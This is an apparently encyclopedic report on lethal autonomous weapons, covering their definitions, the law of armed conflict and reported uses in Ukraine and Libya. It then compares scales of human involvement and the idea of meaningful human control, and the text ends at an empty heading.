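# Lethal autonomous weapons: taxonomies of governance and design approaches

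## What lethal autonomous weapons are and what can go wrong with them

Lethal autonomous weapons are weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. A person launches the weapon or switches it on, and its sensors and software then determine what it strikes and when. They range from warships' automatic anti-missile guns to small drones that compare camera images with stored examples. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference agreed to continue the work for two more years. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that this fell short of the negotiations on binding rules that the UN and many governments had asked for.

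### Definition

No single definition binds all states, but most participants in the debate accept some form of a functional definition, which classifies a weapon by what it does, regardless of what it looks like or how advanced its software is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and develops the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that, once activated, selects and engages one or more targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it. A weapon's critical functions are identifying, selecting and engaging targets. If a person performs these functions, a drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it takes off, navigates and lands by itself.

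Crude and sophisticated weapons work the same way. A sensor measures something such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares the measurement with its target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target (the infrared signature of a type of tank, say). If the two match, it fires or detonates. Moyes (2020), in *Autonomy in weapons systems*, describes this as a process of sensor, calculation and force, in which no human evaluates the sensor data before the weapon applies force. The user therefore knows the profile but not which object or person will set off the strike, or exactly when and where.

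None of this requires artificial intelligence. The term diplomats use, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), can also mislead. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a course unit on arms control from Nonproliferation eLearning, objects to both adjectives because weapons that do not kill can raise the same concerns, and "autonomous" suggests a reasoning agent rather than a machine to which people have delegated certain tasks.

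Some related technologies fall outside the class because a person still decides what to attack. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. The ICRC's definition excludes decision-support software, which recommends or ranks targets but leaves the attack to a person, and weapons that merely "lock on" to a target an operator has already chosen. A weapon that can be switched off still belongs to the class if it selects and engages targets by itself while it is on. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within its sector until a commander turns it off.

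A pressure mine meets the functional definition of an autonomous weapon because it has a sensor and a target profile (any weight above a threshold), and it explodes without anyone deciding at that moment to set it off. The ICRC accepts this and calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Mines differ from the weapons at issue in Geneva mainly in law and mobility. They have their own treaties, including a full prohibition of anti-personnel mines, and they stay where soldiers lay them, whereas the weapons at issue in Geneva can search an area and distinguish several kinds of object. Most discussion of LAWS leaves mines aside for these reasons. Mines remain relevant as a precedent, since armies used them with far fewer constraints than other autonomous weapons and civilians suffered as a result.

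### What the law asks of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Its rules on attacks rest on three principles. Distinction means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds or sickness. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

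These rules bind people. The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstractions that act only through human beings. The treaty text addresses some of the duties expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can carry out technical tasks within an attack, but it has no legal duties and no court can hold it to account. Nonproliferation eLearning infers that new law is needed before such decisions are handed to machines. The ICRC also wants new law, but holds that the existing rules already impose strict constraints and rule out some autonomous weapons.

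A soldier with a rifle can apply the three principles at the moment of firing, but applying them is harder in practice with an autonomous weapon. On the ICRC's reading, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the user has to apply the principles then to every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC concedes that views differ on what counts as an "attack". It supports its reading by citing the CCW's rules on mines, under which laying a mine triggers several duties.

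Nobody can assess every possible strike unless the possibilities are few, so the type of target matters a great deal. An enemy warship, missile or military radar is a military objective by nature, and it will very probably still be one an hour later. A bridge or a civilian lorry becomes a military objective only through its use or purpose, and it can lose that status. People are harder still to assess, because a fighter may drop his weapon, collapse from a wound or raise his hands in the seconds before impact, and a civilian can lawfully be attacked only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

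### Four test cases

Four weapons, in rising order of legal difficulty, serve as test cases in the sections that follow.

The easiest case is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. The US Navy's Phalanx is the usual example. Its target carries no people, moves in a way few other things do, and often has no civilians nearby. The crew can interrupt the gun, but as *Warfare* observes, humans are far less able than the machine to monitor and react, and there is no time to approve each burst when a missile is incoming.

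A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target and then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy searches for radar emitters. According to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, it can find and destroy radars whose precise positions its users did not know before launch. Distinction is manageable if its target profile fits only military radars. Proportionality is harder to manage, because the user cannot know who will be near the radar when the munition reaches it.

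In Ukraine, drones routinely lose their radio link while attacking vehicles because Russian forces jam the signals between drones and their pilots. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, drawing on a Business Insider interview with the former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko, describes how some drones can continue without the link. The operator recognises a target on the video and marks it, and guidance software then tracks it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues to the marked target alone. The Hornet strike drone works this way, and a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module, the TFL-1, that adds the function to other drones. Under the ICRC's definition, this is not an autonomous weapon, since a person selected the target. But nobody can call off the attack after the link is lost, even if the vehicle pulls up beside a bus. And if the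 software loses the marked vehicle and tracks a similar one instead, the machine has selected the target.

The hardest case is an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, a small drone that matches people to a target profile and attacks them. The Turkish Kargu-2 is the best-known candidate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name it as a leading example of loitering munitions that can identify particular people by facial recognition and attack them without operator involvement. The target profile may capture a face or the outline of a body. Whether the person is surrendering, wounded or a civilian depends on conduct and context, which no sensor reading represents.

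### What can go wrong

The most obvious risk is misidentification, in which something other than the intended target matches the target profile and triggers a strike. Poor sensors, cluttered surroundings and enemy action can cause it. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and decoys among the reasons these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

A weapon may also work as designed and still have effects its user did not foresee. Opaque machine-learning software, software that keeps changing after activation, and swarms whose members react to one another make this more likely. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, and that existing law forbids it.

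Accountability may then fail, because criminal law generally requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks, and the person who activated the weapon may not have intended or expected what it did. *Warfare* argues that someone still chose to use the weapon, and that this person is a better candidate for blame than a tool. It accepts that the worry is strongest when the machine behaves unpredictably. The size of the accountability gap therefore depends a good deal on how predictable engineers can make the weapon's behaviour.

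In a "flash war", opposing autonomous systems could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than commanders can step in. No such war has happened, and the concern is based on the direction in which armed forces are moving. Nonproliferation eLearning cites a simulation that the US Air Force's chief of staff presented in 2019, in which a satellite detected an enemy ship, machines relayed the data, and a human decided only whether to fire the missile. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are concerned with a slower path to war. They argue that if machines replace soldiers, leaders lose fewer of their own people and face less political risk in starting a war, and that this effect grows as the weapons improve. They base this argument on past shifts in military technology, not on data about autonomous weapons.

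Proliferation is a risk because much of the technology is small, cheap and civilian in origin. The UN human rights office warned before the 2026 conference that weapons targeting people could become easier for armed groups and criminal organisations to obtain unless states prohibit them, according to Anews.

Another moral objection is that machines should not kill people at all. Nonproliferation eLearning presents the argument that algorithmic targeting reduces people, including combatants, to data points, and so violates their dignity even when every strike is accurate and lawful. Defenders of the weapons compare them with actual soldiers. *Warfare* quotes a Pentagon official who said in 2005 that robots are not afraid and do not forget their orders. It also cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.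 These figures are a serious criticism of soldiers, but they are not evidence that a machine would do better, and they do not answer the dignity objection, which does not depend on error rates.

Better engineering would thus reduce only some of these risks. More accurate sensors should mean fewer mistaken strikes, but they don't address the moral objection, and they make war more tempting if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right.

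### What is in use in 2026

The best-established autonomous weapons are defensive, such as ships' guns and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, with more kinds of targets and settings and more offensive weapons.

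There is much less evidence about weapons that attack people. Drawing on a 2023 survey, Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, and at least 14 models besides the better-known ones with specifications that suggest they could follow or attack individuals. Specifications do not show that the weapons have been used this way, and the researchers complain that governments and makers are vague about whether anyone has switched on the autonomous modes in combat. The case writers cite most is Libya. A UN panel of experts reported on the fighting there in March 2021, and Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a widely repeated passage saying that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The passage describes how the weapons were programmed but does not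 establish that a drone killed anyone in that mode.

Ukraine's use of drones that finish an attack after losing their link is well documented. According to HuffPost, Zhluktenko maintains that every system now deployed keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. Other accounts of one such drone, the Hornet, are hard to reconcile with this. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) reports that experts told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that software then directs them onto military targets as they find them. If both descriptions are correct, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon on some missions but not others, depending on settings and orders that outsiders cannot observe.

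The most detailed evidence of deaths comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone flew in a group of about half a dozen, none of which emitted radio traffic. Its computer module was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the classes of object to attack, which included propane tanks. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop to approve the attack.

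This evidence is better than usual because it includes the weapon's own code, but it comes from one side in the war and through one newspaper. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that operators had directed the drone towards a specific site, where the software chose the aim point. The drone then failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The three people who died were not the target the software had selected.

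The hardware matters for proliferation. The module was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer with versions from $249 that US export controls do not cover, and Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. One of them, the V2U loitering munition, has been used in combat since February 2025. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition.

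A Ukrainian claim goes further but has weaker evidence. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test from two years earlier, based on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. The test used ten quadcopters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. They flew to the front line and then switched to a mode in which they were to find and attack any target in a given area. Piloted drones that went to inspect the result found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. The inference is reasonable, but soldiers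 on an active front can die from other causes, and the only named witness has a commercial interest in drones.

However, the Bulgarian article *Украински AI* states that Ukraine's rules currently forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and a commander told reporters that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. There are also military reasons for caution. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* points out that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own may develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. Even so, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Kyiv tested a fully autonomous system in 2026 against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its partner organisations wrote in November of growing reports that such weapons are being tested and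 deployed. These reports are hard to confirm because, outside the defensive systems, the public record seldom establishes what a human did in a given attack.

### Three ways to manage the risk

There is no standard taxonomy of ways to manage these risks. The following sections sort the approaches by what each relies on to prevent a wrongful strike, a division made for this report that no treaty or UN body has adopted. Human oversight relies on people who approve each attack, or who watch the weapon and can stop it. Restriction relies on rules that limit which targets the weapon may attack, where and for how long, or that ban possession altogether. Technical constraint relies on limits that designers build into the machine. These range from a timer that disarms the weapon to an ethical governor, a software component that stops the weapon from firing unless the situation meets coded legal and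 ethical conditions.

A real weapon operates under some combination of all three, and most proposals mix them. The ICRC's 2021 position would prohibit unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons. For the rest, it would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use, and require effective human supervision with the means to intervene and deactivate. The ICRC's 2026 paper adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary, a limit built into the weapon.

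The borders are sometimes unclear. A one-hour limit can be an order to the crew, which fails if they ignore it, or a timer in the fuze, which fails if it breaks. Disobedience and faulty parts need very different remedies. The drone above the vehicle loses its supervisor if jamming cuts the radio link, but its timer keeps running. A rule confining autonomous attacks to military objectives by nature would have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, if the people who launched the drone had obeyed it.

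## Classifying weapons by the part a human plays

People usually sort autonomous weapons by how much a person still does during an attack. Campaigners, armed forces and researchers have each drawn up a scale for this. The scales classify several real weapons differently, although people routinely mix up their terms, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. Each scale can also put the same weapon in different classes on different days.

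### Three scales

The best-known scale comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction. In a later briefing, Human Rights Watch (2013) used "fully autonomous weapons" to cover both out-of-the-loop weapons and those with a human supervisor whose oversight is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

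The US armed forces use the classes in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and prioritise potential targets, time the shot and home in on the target.
- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated, much as in the ICRC's definition.
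- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed.

A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. The definitions given here come from the 2023 directive, which replaced a 2012 directive with nearly the same definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the drafters had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change makes no difference because they also defined an operator as a person. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security.

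Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who has long campaigned against these weapons, proposed a finer scale of five levels. At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, software lists targets and a person chooses among them. From level 3 up, software selects the target. A person must approve the attack at level 3 and has a limited time to veto it at level 4, while at level 5 the software attacks with no human involvement. Sharkey based the scale on psychological research that separates slow, deliberate reasoning from quick, automatic judgement. He accepted level 2 only if the person deliberates over each choice, and he rejected level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

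The table aligns the scales by what happens in an attack. Human Rights Watch and Just Security match the loop categories to the US classes roughly this way. The position of Sharkey's levels follows from their wording.

| What happens in the attack | Sharkey's level | Loop category | US class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person studies a target and decides to attack it | 1 | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive if the person guides the munition by hand |
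| Software lists targets and a person chooses | 2 | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Software proposes a target and a person must approve | 3 | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, if approving a target counts as selecting it |
| Software selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes in time | 4 | On the loop, or in effect out of it if the veto is too short to use | Operator-supervised autonomous, if the veto can prevent unacceptable damage |
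| Software selects a target and attacks with nobody involved | 5 | Out of the loop | Autonomous |
| A person picks a tank formation and the weapon picks tanks within it | Unclear | Unclear | Semi-autonomous |

### Where the scales disagree

One disagreement is over the word "autonomous". In American usage, a supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, but the loop scale puts supervised and unsupervised weapons in separate categories. A US official who speaks of autonomous weapons therefore includes a ship's gun with an alert crew at the console, while a campaigner who speaks of fully autonomous weapons probably does not.

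The scales also set different tests for supervision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares two imaginary weapons. Weapon A chooses its own target within limits a person has set, and nobody can override the choice. Weapon B does the same, but an operator has a very short time to veto the attack. Weapon A is out of the loop, while Weapon B is on the loop by the letter of the 2012 definition, though Human Rights Watch would call it fully autonomous if the operator could not make real use of the veto. Under the American test, Weapon B is operator-supervised if its designers gave operators the means to stop it before the harm becomes unacceptable. The weapon could meet that test even if the operator stopped it only after one wrong shot, without having judged any target. Sharkey puts Weapon B at level 4, which he considers too little control however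 well the veto works.

Groups of targets are harder to classify. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation looks like a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. But by the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks supposedly from the formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those tanks, and the directive does not settle this. A looser reading of "group" allows a weapon to do more searching on its own while remaining in the least autonomous US class.

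The Ukrainian drone that loses its radio link fits awkwardly on all three scales. Because the operator marked the vehicle, the drone is semi-autonomous, in the loop and arguably at level 1, which puts it in a more controlled class than a ship's gun firing by itself. Yet nobody can stop the drone in the last stretch of its flight, whereas the ship's crew can stop the gun. Firlej and Taeihagh nearly fix this by recording separately who engages the target and who can intervene, but their summary of the US rules has no entry for a weapon that a person aims and nobody can recall.

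### What each class takes for granted

Each class depends on assumptions about people and machines. A later section covers the evidence on how well people meet those assumptions in combat.

Calling a weapon in-the-loop or semi-autonomous assumes that a person can tell from the available picture whether the target is lawful, has time to doubt, and is free to refuse. That person needs independent knowledge of the target and its surroundings at level 1, but at level 3 someone who knows only what the software displays can still press the button. The machine has to show an accurate picture and then hit what the person chose. Some weapons in this class do not recognise their target. The Department of Defense counts certain homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics to maximise the likelihood that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's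 seeker switches on. If a bus is also in view at that moment, the missile may lock on to the bus and would still count as semi-autonomous.

With an on-the-loop weapon, the operator has to watch continuously, recognise a wrong engagement while it is happening and reach the control in time. The communications link has to work as well. The machine must select correctly nearly every time, because the operator is there to catch exceptions and cannot examine every target. It must also stop on command, and the American definition requires this even when the weapon has failed. A stop command that runs through the same faulty software as the firing command would not meet this requirement, so the designers need a way to stop the weapon that does not depend on the part that broke.

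Once an out-of-the-loop weapon is active, its user can no longer intervene. People must therefore know beforehand what the target profile will match, who and what may enter the area, and how long conditions will stay the same. After activation, the weapon must distinguish targets from things that resemble them, and it must either detect any change in circumstances or be somewhere the change does no harm. These requirements are reasonable for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but no existing sensor can meet them when the target is a soldier about to surrender.

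### One gun in three classes

A ship's anti-missile gun, such as the Phalanx, can move between these classes without any change to its hardware or code. If the crew sets it to track incoming missiles and wait for approval before firing, it is in the loop, semi-autonomous and at level 3. If the crew is warned of several missiles and switches the gun to fire by itself while an operator watches, ready to stop it, it is on the loop, operator-supervised and at level 4. If the operator then leaves the console, it is out of the loop and at level 5.

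In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, the retired US Army lawyer Brian Cox makes this point with the C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. He observes that it could qualify for any of the three US classes depending on how soldiers use it. Cox counts this against the classes, but it is a defect only if they are meant to label equipment. If they are meant to describe ways of using a weapon, each mode of the C-RAM can be classified separately. Some proposals accordingly set a required level of control for each kind of mission.

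The American definitions classify semi-autonomous weapons by how their users intend them to work, but operator-supervised weapons by how engineers designed them. On a strict reading, a gun designed for supervision is therefore still operator-supervised when nobody is in the operator's chair. In its approval process, the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and operator-supervised modes as autonomous. This is a sensible precaution because a crew under fire can change the mode quickly.

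Settings can also give a weapon less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". According to Just Security, however, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. An outsider looking at an Altius could not tell which was true on a given mission, and a tired operator might not be able to either. The Department of Defense requires the controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and for a weapon with several modes this may matter more than how the weapon is classified.

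### The charge that the scales measure only one thing

Cox has a better objection than the one about modes. He argues that the American and Human Rights Watch scales both measure a single technical dimension, the degree of human involvement, although a lack of involvement raises different concerns in different uses. A supervised gun that fires at missiles and a supervised quadcopter that hunts people are both classed as "on the loop", which leaves out almost everything that worries critics about the quadcopter.

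A weapon may need a human for some functions and not others, which a single overall level of human involvement would hide. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish at least four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. On their account, a precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but does not choose its target. The SGR-1, a sentry gun made by Samsung, finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but its other functions are not autonomous.

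The article for the Lieber Institute proposes four categories instead:

1. The principal purpose of the weapon.
2. The degree of autonomy it can achieve, mode by mode where it has several.
3. What autonomy contributes to the weapon's functions.
4. The method of programming behind its autonomous functions.

These categories immediately distinguish the ship's gun from the quadcopter, because the gun exists to destroy missiles and the quadcopter to kill people. The fourth category would also separate fixed rules from machine-learned recognition, which engineers cannot inspect line by line as they can fixed rules. Cox presents the list as work in progress and does not say how to score a weapon on each item or how to combine the scores. The list still includes the degree of autonomy, so it adds to the old scales rather than replacing them.

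Cox also makes a more doubtful claim, that humans have still made the targeting decision when the C-RAM fires by itself, because its software applies the judgement of the engineers who wrote it. This is plausible for a mortar round in flight, which is a threat no matter who assesses it. It is much less plausible when the lawfulness of the attack depends on facts that did not exist when the engineers wrote the code, such as who is standing beside the target.

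Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, calls the loop categories inadequate and prefers "graduated autonomy", which divides systems into human-supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. These classes measure much the same thing as the loop categories. Bell mainly adds the requirements that controls become stricter as autonomy rises and that a weapon cut off from communications respond by itself only under strict conditions programmed beforehand.

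### A definition with parts to add

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (draft, November 2026), Lundgren and Wood give up on finding one correct definition. They argue that a definition of a man-made object is a tool, and that different purposes need different definitions. They start from a core definition and add features to suit each purpose.

The definition is close to the functional one that the ICRC and the Pentagon use, but adds two qualifications. "Machine-based" excludes animals and human soldiers, who also select and engage targets by themselves. (The United States studied bats carrying incendiary devices during the Second World War.) "If properly functioning" covers weapons that are temporarily broken, which a strict reading of a rule about weapons that "can" select targets would exclude.

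Lundgren and Wood want the core to be neutral, so that nobody can settle an argument about these weapons just by defining them. They criticise an earlier British definition that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". This was so demanding that the UK could say it had no such weapons and no intention of developing them. They also reject a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states to reach a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that this makes the weapons unlawful by definition, since nobody can properly test a weapon that rewrites itself in the field. The objection seems too strong, because the wording they quote says a weapon "may" also be able to change its own rules, which makes learning in the field optional. A missile can change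 an internal state just by updating its estimate of a target's position.

The four additions that matter most are the level of autonomy, including any ability to learn after activation; the functions that are autonomous; designed lethality; and the target class, people or objects. The draft divides the functions into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Designed lethality is whether the makers intended the weapon to kill. Lundgren and Wood insist on "designed" because whether a weapon actually kills depends largely on its use. A hammer can be lethal, and high explosive can destroy an empty vehicle without hurting anyone. They also list narrower features, including mobility, swarming, explosive force, and electronic or cyber attack.

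Described by these parts, the ship's gun in its automatic mode is a machine-based weapon against objects, fixed to a ship, with level 4 autonomy in the functions from finding to engaging. A quadcopter of the kind the Kargu-2 may be would be a mobile weapon against people, designed to be lethal, with level 5 autonomy in the same functions. These parts also describe the Ukrainian drone better than any of the scales did, as autonomous in tracking and engaging but not in finding or targeting. Lundgren and Wood regard autonomous tracking of a target that a person has already identified as much less troubling than a machine that finds the target and hands it over to a person.

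The framework includes "autonomy of level n" but supplies no scale for n, so the descriptions above use Sharkey's. It also classifies weapons by what they can do, so a user must separately specify which mode the crew has selected. Diplomats cannot use it to decide which features belong in a treaty. Lundgren and Wood say openly that they take no side on which weapons should be allowed, and they ask those who draft definitions to be equally open about the political aims behind them.

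### What the simple scales are still good for

A short scale is enough for some purposes. Lundgren and Wood accept that a broad definition suits basic norms and simple questions of oversight. The loop categories also describe single attacks well, without needing ten features. When the software of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia chose its aim point, the human was out of the loop for that choice.

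These categories can also show which way a policy is moving. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, and predicts a shift to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. That would be a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

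The same report shows how the terms mislead. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person approves the operation and software handles the strikes. "In the loop" is informative only when it refers to a specific decision, such as whether to strike a particular vehicle at a particular moment.

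### Control through design and control during an attack

These scales all focus on what a person does while the weapon is operating, but people also shape its behaviour long before then. Firlej and Taeihagh, who studied how the US government turned the 2012 directive into working rules, distinguish two kinds of human control. Direct control, which they call "finger on the button", is the ability to approve, override or end an engagement as it unfolds. People exercise control by design in advance, by deciding how the weapon will behave, testing whether it does so and reviewing whether it is lawful.

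A person can have control over a weapon without exercising much judgement. The US delegation in Geneva gave the example of an operator who directly controls every shot but reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. The delegation added that automation can carry out human judgement, which is one reason the United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control". The argument has some force, but it is also convenient for a country that wants to build these weapons, because it allows a weapon with no operator to count as an expression of human judgement.

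Direct control fails when the operator is slow, confused, too trusting or cut off, while control by design fails when the battlefield differs from the test range. Control by design also depends on trust that the weapon will behave predictably. Firlej and Taeihagh warn that engineers cannot exhaustively test software that goes on learning, so there is little basis for that trust in weapons that use it. For direct control, they found that the rules they examined gave operators no specific guidance on when or how to override a weapon.

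One provision in the directive combines both. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, or else to end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Firlej and Taeihagh treat the 2012 form of this rule as direct control, but only the request for input really fits that description, because a weapon that ends the engagement by itself is doing what its designers programmed it to do.

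The difference between direct control and control by design matters in practice for a loitering munition like the Harpy, which searches for radars out of its users' sight. If nobody can recall it after launch, only its design can limit what it does next. Someone other than the designers decides when and where to launch it, and neither kind of control fully covers that decision. The Ukrainian drone passes from direct control to control by design in mid-flight, when jamming cuts its link.

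## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep real, informed influence over the use of force, not just a formal role. The loop categories describe whether a person approves or watches an attack, but not whether that person knows enough to refuse. By 2018, virtually all states in the Geneva talks had said that people must keep control over the use of force (Human Rights Watch, 2018), but they have never agreed on what that control requires.

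### From a British promise to a legal principle

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. That March, a defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. A promise of human control does not by itself exclude such an aircraft, because somebody always sets some limits on its mission.

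Article 36 therefore asked Britain to accept a duty of meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and the reasons for treating an object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

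Article 36 (2016) later based meaningful human control on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives a signal, without understanding what is happening, has no substantive control. The organisation also said that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, who need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the weapon and its surroundings. Users must be able to judge and act in time, and may need to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long period. Accountability must extend beyond the commander to the people who make and maintain the weapon.

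People soon began to leave out the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that the shortened phrase could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. An attack may involve several strikes on several objects, so Article 36 does not ask for a decision on every shot, but it worries that armed forces will define "attack" too broadly. If a commander could treat a week of drone strikes across a province as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover them all, and the operation might look lawful overall even if some strikes were not. The commander can assess particular risks to civilians when an attack is limited to a shorter time and a smaller area. Article 36 sets no maximum for either, and accepts that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small one on land. Human Rights Watch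 (2016) also insists on control over individual attacks, but concludes that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started instead from how armed forces control their weapons today. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on sensors and computers for all the information and may have only seconds to decide. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire by themselves while a person supervises. Horowitz and Scharre regard people as in control in both cases, unlike someone who presses a button each time a light bulb comes on. The pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation. From such cases they derive three components:

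1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

They do not settle whether this amounts to a new legal rule. On one view, meaningful human control is only a way of designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. On the other, a weapon that lacks it should be illegal even if its use would break no existing rule. The choice would matter if a machine one day distinguished soldiers from civilians better than people do, because only the second view would still rule it out.

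### Tracking and tracing

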